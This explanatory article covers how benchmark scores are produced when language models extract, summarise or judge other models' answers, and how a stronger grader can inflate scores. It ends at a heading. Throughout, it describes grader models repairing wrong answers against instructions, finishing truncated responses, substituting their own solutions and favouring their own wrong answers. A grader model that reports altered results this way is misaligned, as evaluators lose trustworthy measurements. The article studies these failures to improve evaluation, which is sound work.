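# Using a stronger language model to summarise or grade a weaker model's outputs, and how to keep it from inflating the results

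## How an automated evaluation turns a model's text into a score

An automated evaluation tests a language model on a fixed set of questions, called a benchmark, and uses software rather than people to mark what the model writes. The share of questions marked correct is the model's accuracy. The marking software often includes another language model, according to *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) from NAAIMES, a network through which nine countries and the European Union develop shared methods for testing AI. If the marking model is stronger than the model being tested, the score can partly reflect the marking model's ability.

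From here on, "subject model" means the model whose ability the evaluation is meant to measure. "Grading step" means everything that happens between the subject model's text and the recorded score.

### One question from start to finish

GSM8K is a widely used benchmark of school arithmetic problems, with 1,319 in its test set. One GSM8K problem is roughly this: Brett is 14, and in four years his sister Angela will be three times his current age. How old is she now? Angela will be 3 × 14 = 42 in four years, so she is 42 − 4 = 38 now. The benchmark stores 38 as the reference answer, the answer it treats as correct.

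Suppose the subject model writes: "In four years Angela will be 3 × 14 = 42. So now she is 42 − 4 = 38. #### 38". The working before the hash signs is its reasoning trace. The four hash signs are a GSM8K convention for marking the final answer. A short program copies the number after them and compares it with the stored correct answer, 38. It records a 1 if they match and a 0 if the number is wrong or missing. The model's score is the total of these marks divided by the number of problems.

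A real response may not contain an answer to extract. In *Cascaded Information Disclosure for Generalized Evaluation of Problem Solving Capabilities*, Yan, Sawada and Goyal (2025) gave this problem to Gemma-2-9B, a small model from Google, using a standard software package called the Language Model Evaluation Harness. Gemma restated parts of the question, offered to help with anything else and stopped. The harness found no number, so it recorded "[invalid]", which counts as wrong.

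The same model, Gemma, did better on a rewritten version of the problem. Yan and colleagues replaced the names and quantities with variables, and Gemma wrote a correct formula, the multiplier times Brett's age minus the number of years. Another model turned the formula into code, and a computer put in 3, 14 and 4 and got 38. Gemma therefore received opposite marks on essentially the same problem. Because the question changed too, the pair does not isolate the effect of the grading step. It does show that a mark of 1 can stand for different achievements, since in the successful run Gemma set up the equation and the computer did the arithmetic.

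### The parts of the grading step

Evaluators build grading steps from a few kinds of component, which are easiest to tell apart by their inputs and outputs.

| Component | Reads | Writes | On Angela's age |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject model | The question | A reasoning trace and, usually, a final answer | "3 × 14 = 42, and 42 − 4 = 38" |
| Extractor | The response | The final answer stated there, or a sign that there is none | 38 |
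| Summariser | The response | A shorter account of it | "Tripled 14, subtracted 4, answered 38" |
| Projector | The reasoning, plus answer options or missing values | An option or number that a program can check | Formula turned into code, giving 38 |
| Judge | The response or its final answer, usually with the question and reference answer | A verdict or mark | "Correct" |

Few evaluations use all of these. An extractor can be a fixed text pattern, like the search for hash signs above, or a language model. *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces* (2026) describes a model extractor for GSM8K in which GPT-4o-mini receives the full response and returns either a bare number or the word NONE. An ordinary comparison with the reference answer then determines the mark, so the extractor does not judge correctness.

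Summarisers are more common inside larger systems than in grading. *ODSA* (2026), which coordinates many attempts at one hard problem, has a summariser that reads an attempt's reasoning once and lists its steps with their intermediate results. The summariser is instructed to flag unsupported claims, not patch them. Its list goes to a coordinating model rather than a grader, but the instruction suits grading just as well, because a patched summary describes a better solution than the one the subject model wrote.

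A projector picks an option or a number based on the subject model's text, and a program checks that choice against the reference answer, while a judge decides itself whether the answer is right. Yan and colleagues call the score from a projector objective accuracy and the share of favourable verdicts from a judge subjective accuracy. They warn against comparing the two directly, since subjective accuracy depends heavily on the judge's own style. A projector's mistakes are also easier to audit than those of a judge that only outputs "correct", because anyone can check whether the subject model's text supports the option the projector picked.

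Judges differ in how much information they receive. In *Aligning Language Models with Selective Prediction* (2026), the judge receives the question, the reference answer and the subject model's final answer, and replies YES or NO. The researchers withheld the reasoning trace to avoid biasing the judge. *The Linguistic Knowledge Benchmark* (2026) uses six text patterns to find the chosen letter in responses to multiple-choice questions, and sends a response to a language model only if none of them match. It sends short written answers, without the reasoning trace, to three judges from different companies and uses the majority verdict. Each recorded mark is labelled with the method that produced it, so readers can separate the answers matched by a pattern from those that needed a model.

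### Marking the answer or marking the reasoning

All the examples so far grade only the subject model's final answer. Under this kind of scoring, a response that says "Angela is 24 years older than Brett, so she is 14 + 24 = 38" earns full credit even though it doesn't justify the 24. Some evaluators want to grade only the answer. *Not All Proofs Are Equal* (2026) instructs its judge not to grade the steps and to check only whether the final result is mathematically equivalent to the reference answer.

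Scoring the reasoning is much more demanding, because the grader has to follow the argument, find the step that fails and decide how much the failure matters. *Towards Robust Mathematical Reasoning* (Luong, Hwang et al., 2025) presents one benchmark for short answers and another for proofs, both with problems at the level of the International Mathematical Olympiad. For the 400 short-answer problems, a language model extracts the final answer and compares it with the reference. For the 60 proof problems, human experts award up to seven points each. Grok 4 got 73.1% of the short answers right but earned only 18.6% of the points on the harder half of the proofs. Part of that gap is due to difficulty, since the two sets contain different problems, but the researchers also note that guessing a short answer is often much easier than deriving it.

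They also built an automatic grader for the proofs, which receives the problem, the candidate proof, a reference solution and marking guidelines. They judged it a reasonable stand-in for experts but still used human marks for their main proof results. For the main short-answer results they relied on the automatic short-answer grader, because they considered checking a short answer to be mostly format matching.

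### The same text, three scores

The way an evaluation matches answer formats can change a score more than a new generation of models does. Verma (2026) demonstrates this in *Inference for Reasoning Models*, a book published in August 2026, with an experiment on Qwen3-8B, a small open-weight model from Alibaba. Verma ran the model once on all 1,319 GSM8K test problems, with a limit of 512 tokens (word fragments) per response, and saved the outputs. Verma then applied three different answer-extraction rules to the same text.

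| Extraction rule | Marked correct | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Last number anywhere in the response | 1,192 | 90.37% |
| Number after the four hash signs | 1,159 | 87.87% |
| Number after a phrase such as "answer is" or a closing equals sign, otherwise the last number | 720 | 54.59% |

The highest and lowest scores differ by 35.78 percentage points. Percentage points measure the difference between two percentages. A rise from 50% to 60% is ten percentage points, but a relative increase of 20%.

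The loose phrase-and-equals rule failed because it often picked up intermediate arithmetic. On Angela's problem, it might stop at "3 × 14 = 42" and mark the model wrong even though it went on to write 38. The hash-sign rule missed answers elsewhere in the response. Verma does not conclude that reading the last number works in general, and other experiments show why that conclusion would be wrong.

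In *zip2zip++* (2026), a 14-billion-parameter model answered correctly but then began an unrelated new problem in 275 of 1,319 responses. It scored 49% under the last-number rule and 66% under the hash-sign rule. *vSkipper* (2026) compared an ordinary model with a version that skips some of its layers to save computation. The modified version sometimes added "Confidence: 95%" after its answer, and the last-number rule recorded 95 as the answer. The ordinary model tended to write answers like "#### $21", and the hash-sign rule rejected about a fifth of its responses. As a result, the modification appeared to lower accuracy by 5.53 points under the last-number rule and raise it by 5.31 points under the hash-sign rule. Both research teams settled on reading the number after the hash signs if there is one, and the last number otherwise.

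Answer extraction can also make an intervention look as if it improved a model's reasoning. In *CAVEWOMAN*, Adeyemi, Rossi and Dernoncourt (2026) told models to answer in clipped language. Gemma-4-E4B appeared to gain 35.3 points on a set of science and mathematics questions, but the share of its responses in which the extractor could find any answer also rose, from 49% to 88%. The researchers attribute the gain to answers being easier to extract, and they now report such improvements only if the extractor could already find an answer in at least 95% of the unclipped responses.

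These effects can be larger than the ones researchers set out to measure. *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (2026) studied the effects of compressing a model by storing its weights at lower precision. Switching between GSM8K's two built-in extraction rules changed the marks on 91 of 200 responses, even though the responses stayed the same. That was more than 1.5 times as many as compression changed.

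A larger benchmark would not help, because this is not sampling error. Sampling error has its own measure, the standard error: roughly, how far a measured accuracy tends to fall from the accuracy the model would show on an unlimited supply of similar questions. For an accuracy *p* on *n* independent questions, Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives it as

√( *p* (1 − *p*) / *n* ).

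If a model answers 80 of 100 questions correctly, its score has a standard error of √(0.8 × 0.2 / 100) = 0.04, or four percentage points. A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors to each side of the score. The formula is valid only if the questions are independent. For benchmarks that ask several questions about one passage, Miller found true standard errors up to three times as large. NIST, the US standards institute, has since described more complex statistical models that in many cases quantify the uncertainty more precisely.

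The simple formula gives an interval of about 1.6 points either way for Verma's 90.37% and about 2.7 points either way for the 54.59%. Each score looks reasonably precise, but they are almost 36 points apart. The standard error covers only the uncertainty from sampling the questions and assumes every mark is correct.

### Why evaluators use a language model, and often a strong one

Fixed rules err mostly by rejecting correct answers. In *StudyBench* (2026), a benchmark of olympiad-style problems, a rule-based checker examined 6,720 answers from Qwen3-8B and accepted 739. A DeepSeek language model then checked the 5,981 rejected answers and accepted another 1,753, many of them algebraic rearrangements of the reference answer or the same quantity in different notation. If all these verdicts are right, the rules accepted 739 of 2,492 correct answers, or 29.65%.

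That percentage is the checker's sensitivity, the share of correct responses that a grading step marks correct. Specificity is the share of incorrect responses that it marks incorrect. Low sensitivity lowers a model's score, and low specificity raises it. *StudyBench* treats the language model's verdicts as the truth, so its figure doesn't measure how many wrong answers the language model marked correct.

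NAAIMES advises evaluators to check any automated scoring against human judgements on a representative sample, and Luong and colleagues did so for their short-answer grader. The grader accepted 517 of the 525 responses that experts found correct, a sensitivity of 98.5%, and rejected 274 of the 275 they found incorrect, a specificity of 99.6%. No fixed rule discussed here comes close to both figures on free-form text. However, the responses all came from two strong models, Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3, and a weaker model's muddled or unfinished answers might be harder to grade.

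A grader needs to be flexible because correct answers come in many forms. If the reference answer is the union of two intervals, (−∞, −4) ∪ (−4, ∞), then "all real numbers except −4" is also right, but a text pattern won't match it. Evaluators can avoid this by choosing only questions with plain numerical answers, but that narrows what they can test. Rigid matching also penalises some models more than others. Yan and colleagues scored the same formulas once with a rule and once with Phi-4, a language model from Microsoft. Qwen2.5-7B scored 48% with the rule and 70% with Phi-4, while the larger Qwen2.5-32B scored 95% with both, so the rule made the gap between the two models look nearly twice as wide.

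Some evaluations use a small model as the judge. *Aligning Language Models with Selective Prediction* uses Llama-3.1-8B and compares its verdicts with those of two other judges. But there are good reasons to prefer a strong judge. Recognising that two expressions are equivalent takes some of the knowledge that the question tests, and a small model may misread a long or confused response. *KV Cache Steering for Controlling Frozen LLMs* (2025) used a dozen text patterns to extract answers. The researchers had considered using a language model, but lacked the computing power for one large enough to do the job well. They report that extraction errors remained common.

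Fair comparison is another reason to use a strong grader. NAAIMES recommends using the same grader for every model in a comparison, and a grader that can handle the best model's answers will usually be far more capable than the weakest model. Luong and colleagues built their grader on Gemini 2.5 Pro, which solved 68.2% of their olympiad problems when tested as a subject. Claude Sonnet 4, marked by the same grader, solved 23.0%, so the grader could have solved, unaided, many of the problems that Claude Sonnet 4 missed.

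## How a grader's own ability can enter another model's score

A grader's ability to solve the problem distorts the subject model's score only when the grader contributes to the answer it is grading. It might fill a gap in the response, or ignore the response and solve the problem itself (re-solving). Any credit the subject model gets for the grader's work is leakage.

### What counts as leakage

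Leakage has occurred if the score is higher than the subject model's text supports. Suppose the subject model correctly sets up 3 × 14 − 4 on Angela's problem but writes 36 as its answer. A summariser condenses this to "Tripled 14, subtracted 4, answered 38", and a program compares 38 with the reference answer and records a 1. The correct score is 0, because the subject model answered 36. If this happens on 5 questions out of 100, the overall score is five percentage points too high.

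The comparison keeps the marking standard the same, whether generous or strict, and removes only what the grader added. Graders may still use their own knowledge to understand a response. For instance, a grader has to know that "thirty-eight" means 38. That knowledge becomes leakage only when it adds something the subject model did not write.

A grader that swaps in its own answer can also lower the subject model's score, for example by replacing a correct 38 with a wrong 36. This isn't leakage, which would raise the score, but it comes from the same behaviour.

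### Five routes into the score

The summary that turned 36 into 38 corrected an error, and the best measurements of this kind of correction come from handwriting. Kawakatsu and Ishiyama (2026), in *DiploMat*, assembled false equations such as 37 × 9 = 533 from recorded pen strokes, so they knew every digit on the page. They then asked vision-language models, which read both images and text, to transcribe them. They counted a transcription as a "repair" if the model changed the wrong digit to the right one, in this case writing 333. Misreading a digit can produce the same change by chance, so they also estimated how many repairs each model's ordinary digit confusions would produce. On 300 equations, read three times each, ten open-weight models made 431 repairs, against about 42 expected by chance. In 218 of those repairs, the same model had read the digit correctly every time when the image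 showed only digits, with no operator or equals sign, so difficulty reading the digits doesn't explain the effect. In a second test, repairs made up between 1.0% and 10.4% of each model's readings of false equations.

A repaired equation is true and well formed, so nothing later in the grading step can detect the change. But when told to copy typed equations, the same models repaired them at most 0.7% of the time. Most graders of language models read typed text, so plain copying is probably safe. Summaries are riskier because the summariser has to reword the response. *Decomposed Entailment for Factuality Checking and Hallucination Detection*, a 2026 fact-checking method, avoids rewording. Its extraction prompt requires each claim word for word, even if the claim is contradictory, so that the check does not run on "a silently corrected paraphrase".

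Telling a model not to correct errors reduces its corrections but doesn't eliminate them. In *DiploMat*, an instruction to copy exactly what was written reduced repairs in all ten models, yet six still made far more repairs than their confusions predicted. *Do VLMs Read or Rewrite?* (2026) tested a similar instruction on document images with scrambled or altered words. The instruction cut the extra errors by roughly 30–50% in two small models, but slightly increased their errors on clean text. Yu, Liu and colleagues (2026) graded calculus quizzes at the University of California, Irvine, in *Evaluating AI Grading on Real-World Handwritten College Mathematics*. Their transcribing model was told not to correct students' mistakes, but still did so in less than 2% of samples.

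A grader can also supply a missing step. Suppose the subject model writes, "Three times 14 is 42, so Angela is 38." The final answer is correct, but the response never explains how it got from 42 to 38, which matters if the evaluation scores the reasoning. A capable grader can infer that 42 is Angela's age in four years and may mistakenly attribute that explanation to the response.

*The Open Proof Corpus* (2025), a collection of graded proofs written by language models, has a rule for this problem. If a proof calls a step trivial and the reason isn't immediately obvious, judges must assume that the model does not know how to derive it. They may forgive a skipped step that follows with little work. *Locally Sound, Globally Insufficient* (2026), a study of questions that need several linked facts, uses a different rule. A response may omit an inference that follows from the claims it states,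 but annotators mark it incomplete if it omits a premise, even if the source material contains that premise. Under this rule, the response about Angela is incomplete because it never mentions the four years.

A grader's ability can enter the score in a third way, when the grader finishes a truncated answer. Evaluators limit the length of responses, as Verma did, so a response can break off at "In four years Angela will be 42. So now she is". Language models are built to continue text, so a grader asked for the final answer may complete the sentence. Yu and colleagues saw an extreme case, in which the transcribing model sometimes wrote a full solution when students left an answer box blank or nearly blank. Printing "Solution" and "Final Answer" inside the boxes and using a more explicit prompt suppressed this behaviour.

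Explicit rules can stop a grader from completing unfinished responses itself. The annotation rules for *xVerify* (2025), a model trained to check answers, require a truncated response to be judged on any clear answer it gave before the cutoff, and marked wrong if it gave none. *SCI-Verifier* (2025), a similar checker for scientific questions, gives incomplete responses a separate label, which earns no credit but lets evaluators count the failures caused by the length limit.

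If the subject model gives several answers, the grader may pick the right one. "She is 38 or 46, depending on whether we subtract or add the four years" contains the correct answer but leaves the hard part undecided. A grader that records 38 has made the decision itself. Evaluators have adopted quite different rules for such responses:

- *Inference-Time Steering for Cross-Lingual Factual Consistency in LLMs* (2026) takes the first valid answer in a list, or the concluding one if the response reasons step by step or corrects itself.
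- *HLE-Verified* (2026) has its extractor return every answer, separated by commas, which leaves the decision to a later stage.
- *xVerify* treats a response that keeps changing its answer without settling as wrong.
- *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025) tells its judge to accept a response if any part of it contains the correct information.

The first rule would accept "38 or 46" and reject "46 or 38", which is arbitrary but does not depend on whether the grader can solve the problem. The last rule is deliberately generous and accepts both orders, but the extra credit comes from the reference answer rather than the grader's own reasoning.

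A fifth route, in multiple-choice questions, is guessing from the options. Suppose the options are 34, 38, 42 and 46, and the subject model writes only, "We need to triple Brett's age and allow for the four years." No option follows from this text without further work. A projector that must choose one can do that work itself, eliminate implausible options, or guess at random and be right a quarter of the time. Yan and colleagues told their projector not to solve the problem, but it still had to pick an option. Ning, Li and Yu suggest in *Revision or Re-Solving?* (2026) that a strong model reviewing a weak model's multiple-choice answer can often discard the weak model's reasoning and work out the answer from its own knowledge. Allowing the projector to reply "none supported" would at least remove the need to guess.

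### Errors that resemble leakage

A language model can raise another model's score by finding an answer that a rigid rule missed. If the subject model ends with "Angela is thirty-eight" and the rule accepts only a number after four hash signs, the subject model deserves the extra mark. The 36-point spread between Verma's extraction rules came entirely from differences in which answers the rules picked up, because no language model took part in the extraction.

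A stronger grader can raise a score by recovering answers the weaker model gave or by supplying its own. *From Next-Token to Mathematics* (2024) used a fixed rule to extract answers, then had Llama-3 70B reread only the responses marked wrong. This second pass could only raise scores or leave them unchanged, so we can't tell from an increase alone whether Llama recovered answers or supplied them. The researchers looked for undeserved marks and found only a handful across all models. In their example, the correct answer is 2, and the rule takes the 2 from "On day 2, Sally bought 9 dolls." This chance match inflates the score, but it isn't leakage of the grader's ability, because neither model solved the problem.

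Other evidence suggests that a model can extract answers without changing them. *LogicSkills* (2026), a benchmark of formal logic, audited 100 extracted answers and found five that looked unfaithful. Human reviewers found only one clear extraction error among the five, in which the extractor missed a revision that the subject model had made partway through its answer. In another case, the extractor copied a malformed formula without repairing it. The audit classed this as a failure to normalise the answer, but repairing the formula could have credited the subject model with a correction it never made.

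A model's score also depends on how evaluators treat unreadable responses. *The Linguistic Knowledge Benchmark* leaves a multiple-choice response out of the accuracy calculation if neither its text patterns nor its fallback judge can read it. *Same Answer, New Box* (2026), which studies how much of a training method's apparent benefit comes from better formatting, counts such responses as wrong. Excluding them would let an extractor raise its accuracy by skipping hard questions. The stricter policy also removes any reason to guess, but it penalises some correct answers that are badly formatted.

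General leniency is a different problem, in which a grader may understand exactly what is wrong and still give too many points. *RealMath-Eval* (2026) compared how model judges and experts marked students' work. In two of its worked cases, the judge named the student's key error but still scored the work too high. *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?* (2026) describes a grader that declared a proof's opening definition incorrect, noted that two later steps relied on it, and gave partial credit for both. Neither grader had repaired the argument. A clearer marking scheme might fix such errors. Hiding the problem from the grader makes re-solving harder but would not fix them.

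Test questions can also appear in the subject model's training data. A model that has memorised "38" may write it without being able to solve the problem. The score then overstates the model's ability, and changing the grader can't fix this because the answer is in the model's own text. Using problems published after the model's training ended, as Ning and colleagues did for their programming tasks, reduces the risk of memorisation. It doesn't prevent leakage from the grader, because a strong grader can solve new problems too. A grader that has memorised the answers can leak more of them into the score.

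### Self-preference and the case for strong graders

Judges also tend to favour their own outputs when comparing them with another model's. This self-preference gives undeserved credit to the judge, whereas leakage gives it to the subject model. The distinction matters because research on self-preference provides the strongest argument for using strong graders.

Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?*, had 11 models compare their own responses with those of seven other models. They used mathematics, factual and programming questions with known answers, so they could tell when a model was right to prefer its own response. Each model judged every pair twice, once in each order, to cancel any preference for whichever response came first.

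The researchers found that, on pairs in which exactly one response was correct, judges that answered the questions more accurately themselves also judged more accurately. The correlation was 0.80 for mathematics, 0.71 for factual questions and 0.90 for programming, where 1 would be a perfect straight-line relationship. Much of the self-preference was also legitimate. When the largest Qwen and Llama judges preferred their own answer to a mathematics problem in these pairs, that answer was correct about 97% and 95% of the time, respectively. On this evidence, replacing a strong grader with a weak one to avoid leakage would produce more wrong verdicts.

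But the strong judges were bad at recognising their own mistakes. When Qwen2.5-72B's answer was wrong and the other model's was right, it still chose its own 86% of the time in mathematics and 73% on factual questions. This is compatible with the 97% figure because its answer was rarely the wrong one.

Having judges assess their own work also weakens the argument for strong graders. Suppose a judge compares its own answer with another model's in 100 pairs, each with one correct answer, and its own is correct in 95. If it always chose its own answer without reading either, its judging accuracy would be 95%, and 95% of its self-preference would count as legitimate. A better solver doing the same would score higher on both measures. Some of the correlation between solving and judging ability may therefore come from this setup, and a grader marking another model's answer has no such advantage.

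*Judging the Judges* (2024) supports using strong graders and avoids this complication because its judges marked another model's answers. As judge quality fell, the judges quickly became worse at rejecting wrong answers. Using a weak grader therefore does not prevent inflated scores, because although it may re-solve fewer problems correctly, it accepts more wrong answers.

Chen and colleagues found that judges showed less harmful self-preference when they reasoned before giving a verdict, especially if they had been trained to produce long reasoning traces. The extra reasoning can help a grader notice that its first impression was wrong, but it also lets the grader solve the problem itself, which can leak its own ability into the other model's score.

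### Answers that are implied but never stated

The definition of leakage depends on what a text "supports", which is not always obvious. For example, if the subject model writes "In four years Angela will be 42" and stops there without being cut off, it is unclear whether the text supports the answer 38.

*Reasoning Under Uncertainty* (2025) used a model judge for one of its probability tasks because many responses implied an answer without stating it clearly. The judge agreed with human verdicts on 99 of 100 responses. People and models can evidently agree on what a response means when the task is as simple as this one, which was to identify the most likely outcome. Agreement is less reassuring when the missing part of a response is hard to work out, because a person who knows the answer can fill it in as easily as the judge can.

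Some graders accept answers that only imply the reference answer. For example, the prompt in *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* (2026) counts an answer as correct if it "matches, implies or covers" the reference. This is reasonable for factual questions, where "the capital of France" means Paris, but too broad for mathematics. The facts in Angela's problem already imply 38, so a subject model could be marked correct for repeating the question.

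*First Try Matters* (2025), a study of how reasoning models check their own work, uses a narrower rule. Its extractor looks for lines that state the answer or determine it uniquely after only trivial final steps, and it must not derive the solution again. Deciding which steps are trivial is still difficult. Subtracting 4 from 42 would be trivial at the end of an olympiad problem, but it is half the work in Angela's problem. A sensible test is whether the benchmark is meant to measure the missing step. If it is, the grader shouldn't perform that step, so "In four years Angela will be 42" should get no credit on GSM8K.

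The same test applies when a subject model answers "3 × 14 − 4" without working it out. A grader that accepts any expression equal to 38 would mark this correct. On GSM8K, which tests arithmetic, that gives the subject model credit for a calculation it didn't do. Yan and colleagues deliberately had a computer do the arithmetic for every model, but their score measures whether a model can set up the right formula, so the computer's contribution isn't leakage. It would be a problem only if someone read the result as an ordinary GSM8K score.

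Unclear notation can be mistaken for a missing step. One of the calculus students in Yu and colleagues' study wrote a denominator that could be read as 1 − 2/3 or as the mixed number 1⅔. The transcribing model chose the subtraction, which is mathematically correct. Unlike the repairs in *DiploMat*, this reading was supported by the student's own work, because the next line multiplied by 3, which makes sense only if the denominator was 1/3. If the page had ended at the ambiguous fraction, the model's choice would have rested on its knowledge of calculus.

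### What substitution does to a comparison

A simple model shows how re-solving changes a comparison between subject models. It is an illustration, not a fit to data. Let *s* be the subject model's true score and *j* the grader's unaided accuracy on the same questions. Let *λ* be the share of questions on which the grader substitutes its own answer. If it marks all the other questions perfectly, then

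observed score = (1 − *λ*) *s* + *λj*.

Suppose the grader can solve 80% of the questions (*j* = 80%) and substitutes its own answer on a fifth of them (*λ* = 0.2).

| True score | From the subject's own answers | From the grader's answers | Observed score | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 24 | 16 | 40% | +10 |
| 60% | 48 | 16 | 64% | +4 |
| 80% | 64 | 16 | 80% | 0 |
| 90% | 72 | 16 | 88% | −2 |

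Subtracting *s* from the formula gives a change of *λ*(*j* − *s*). The further a subject model is below the grader, the more it gains, and a subject model better than the grader loses points. Because these are net changes, an unchanged score doesn't prove that the grader added nothing. The 80% model's score stays the same, but if its successes and the grader's are unrelated, it gains 3.2 points on questions it got wrong and loses 3.2 on questions it got right.

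Subtracting one subject model's observed score from another's cancels the grader's contribution, *λj*, and leaves the true gap multiplied by 1 − *λ*. The 30-point gap between the first two models shrinks to 24. Using the same grader for every model, as NAAIMES recommends, keeps the models in the right order in this example but doesn't restore the true gap.

A stronger grader raises all the scores by the same amount, so it doesn't narrow the gap any further. If *j* were 95% instead of 80%, every model in the table would gain another three points. Under these assumptions, the narrower gaps that Yan and colleagues generally saw with stronger projectors would have to come from more frequent substitution or some other cause.

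The formula assumes that substitution is independent of correctness. Whether the grader steps in must be unrelated both to whether the subject model is right and to whether the grader itself would be right. Neither is likely to hold exactly. Graders have more reason to step in when a response is muddled or unfinished, and such responses are more often wrong. In the extreme case, the grader replaces only wrong answers. If it replaces a fifth of those and gets 80% of the replacements right, the observed score is

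*s* + (1 − *s*) × 0.2 × 0.8.

True scores of 30%, 60% and 90% then become 41.2%, 66.4% and 91.6%, so even the subject model that is better than the grader gains. The real gains would probably be smaller, because the questions a subject model misses tend to be harder for the grader too.

The other part of the assumption can fail in the opposite direction. Qwen2.5-72B's tendency to favour its own wrong answers suggests that a grader might mark a correct response wrong when the grader's own answer is mistaken. Subject models would then lose more marks than the simple formula predicts. Chen and colleagues' judges chose between two complete responses, though, so a grader marking a single answer may behave differently.

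*λ* can differ between subject models. A weaker model may leave more answers unfinished, so the grader may substitute its own answers more often, which can reverse a ranking. Suppose two models have true scores of 55% and 60%, and the grader, which can still solve 80% of the questions, substitutes its own answer on 30% of the first model's responses but only 10% of the second's. The weaker model then scores 62.5% and the stronger one 62%.

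## Measuring how often a stronger model solves the task again

You can't tell from the final score how often a grader substituted its own answer. Ning and colleagues measured something similar in a setting where a strong model reviews a weak model's draft and writes an improved answer. They asked how much of the improvement depends on the draft and how much the strong model would have achieved without it.

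### Four runs on the same questions

Ning and colleagues ran each question under four conditions and recorded the accuracy in each:

- *x*₁: the weak model answers alone.
- *x*₂: the strong model receives the question and the weak model's draft, and revises the draft.
- *x*₃: the strong model answers alone, using the same prompt as the weak model.
- *x*₄: the strong model receives the same review prompt as in *x*₂, but with a null draft, which looks like an answer and has no relevant content.

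The gain from adding the strong model is *x*₂ − *x*₁, which splits into three parts:

*x*₂ − *x*₁ = (*x*₂ − *x*₄) + (*x*₄ − *x*₃) + (*x*₃ − *x*₁).

*x*₃ and *x*₄ each appear on the right-hand side once with a plus and once with a minus, so they cancel. The equation therefore holds for any four accuracies, whether or not the parts are independent.

The re-solving effect, *x*₃ − *x*₁, is how much better the strong model does than the weak one when each works alone. The scaffold effect, *x*₄ − *x*₃, is what the strong model gains from the review prompt and an empty template. The content effect, *x*₂ − *x*₄, is the value of what the weak model wrote, because only the draft differs between those two runs. A negative content effect means the drafts did more harm than good.

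For multiple-choice questions, the null draft is two stock reasons and an answer letter. The first reason is "This answer considers several possibilities but does not address the current question." A fixed formula picks the letter, so A, B, C and D come up about equally often. For programming problems, the null draft is a valid Python stub that does nothing.

The weak model's answer to a different question is a poor stand-in for no information, because text from another question can help, distract or have little effect. Ning and colleagues rejected this control because a real answer can carry over useful information, such as a formula that both questions need. Li and Goyal (2025), in *Off-Trajectory Reasoning*, interrupted models partway through mathematics problems with the opening fifth of their own reasoning about another problem. On problems that all 15 models had otherwise solved in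 every attempt, average accuracy fell to 74.9%. The model with the best ordinary mathematics score recovered only 33.4% of the time, while the small Qwen3-1.7B recovered 98.4% of the time. In *Safe to Omit, Worth Omitting?* (2026), a study of models that exchange messages, a message about another question changed fewer answers than the real message did.

### Multiple-choice questions: the draft hardly matters

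Ning and colleagues tested two pairs of models. In pair 1, GPT-5-mini reviewed drafts by Gemini Flash Lite, and in pair 2, Gemini Flash reviewed drafts by GPT-4o-mini. The questions came from GPQA Diamond (198 graduate-level science questions), Humanity's Last Exam (HLE; 451 expert-level questions from many fields), and LiveCodeBench (1,054 programming problems). Accuracies below are percentages, and effects are in percentage points.

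| Benchmark and pair | *x*₁ weak alone | *x*₂ real draft | *x*₃ strong alone | *x*₄ null draft | Re-solving | Scaffold | Content |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA, pair 1 | 61.6 | 79.3 | 76.3 | 74.7 | +14.6 | −1.5 | +4.5 |
| GPQA, pair 2 | 33.3 | 87.4 | 89.9 | 90.4 | +56.6 | +0.5 | −3.0 |
| HLE, pair 1 | 12.6 | 20.2 | 17.5 | 18.4 | +4.9 | +0.9 | +1.8 |
| HLE, pair 2 | 11.3 | 37.5 | 41.7 | 39.9 | +30.4 | −1.8 | −2.4 |
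| LiveCodeBench, pair 1 | 50.6 | 83.9 | 61.1 | 87.0 | +10.5 | +25.9 | −3.1 |
| LiveCodeBench, pair 2 | 28.5 | 78.1 | 43.1 | 86.0 | +14.6 | +42.9 | −7.9 |

On GPQA, pair 2's revised answers were 54 points more accurate than the drafts. Gemini Flash scored slightly higher than the revised answers without seeing a draft, so sending it the questions directly would have worked at least as well.

The content effect of −3.0 points is not statistically significant. Ning and colleagues used McNemar's test, which considers only the questions whose result differs between two runs. Gemini Flash was right only with the real draft on 4 questions and only with the null draft on 10. The test statistic is (|4 − 10| − 1)² / (4 + 10), or about 1.8, which is below the 3.84 threshold for significance at the 5% level. An approximate 95% confidence interval for the effect runs from −6.7 to +0.6 points, so any benefit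 from the drafts was probably small. The same calculation for pair 1 gives −0.2 to +9.2 points, so the drafts in that pair could have helped considerably. Pair 1's weak model was also much better, with 61.6% of its answers correct.

According to the published counts, GPT-4o-mini got 132 of the GPQA questions wrong. When given those wrong drafts, Gemini Flash answered 110 of the 132 correctly. Treating the revised answers as GPT-4o-mini's own would raise its reported score from 33.3% to 87.4%.

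Strong reviewers also overwrote correct answers. On HLE, Gemini Flash Lite answered 57 questions correctly, and GPT-5-mini kept the correct answer on only 20 after reading the draft. The overall score still rose because GPT-5-mini gained far more on the questions Gemini Flash Lite had missed.

These results don't prove that the strong model ignored the drafts, because a reviewer that fixed each draft's errors could reach the same accuracy as one that started afresh. Ning and colleagues therefore describe the gains as consistent with re-solving. The distinction matters little for a benchmark score, because the strong model supplied the correct answer in both cases.

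### Programming: an empty template helps and a weak draft hurts

The scaffold effect was by far the largest on LiveCodeBench. GPT-5-mini solved 87.0% of the problems when given a stub and told to improve it, compared with 61.1% when told to write a solution. Ning and colleagues suggest that the stub turns open-ended solving into completing a program, which leads the model to handle input and output properly. With a more generic stub that lacked the required function name, accuracy barely changed, falling from 87.0% to 86.4% in pair 1 and from 86.0% to 85.1% in pair 2, so the gain did not come from the name.

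In both pairs, the reviewer did significantly worse with real drafts than with empty stubs. In pair 1, the content effect was −0.6 points on easy problems, −3.4 on medium ones and −5.1 on hard ones. Ning and colleagues suggest that a draft program commits the reviewer to particular choices, such as how to parse the input, and the reviewer patches those choices when it should start again.

It makes sense to measure leakage by adding the scaffold and re-solving effects, because neither depends on anything the weak model wrote. Their sum, *x*₄ − *x*₁, is what the strong model contributes when it has nothing to read. On LiveCodeBench, that sum is 36.4 points in pair 1 and 57.5 in pair 2. The strong model's ability therefore shows up differently in programming than in multiple choice, but the improvement came from the strong model in both cases. The comparison also shows that a grader's score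 when it answers alone (*x*₃) can badly underestimate what it can do under a different prompt.

### Swapping the roles

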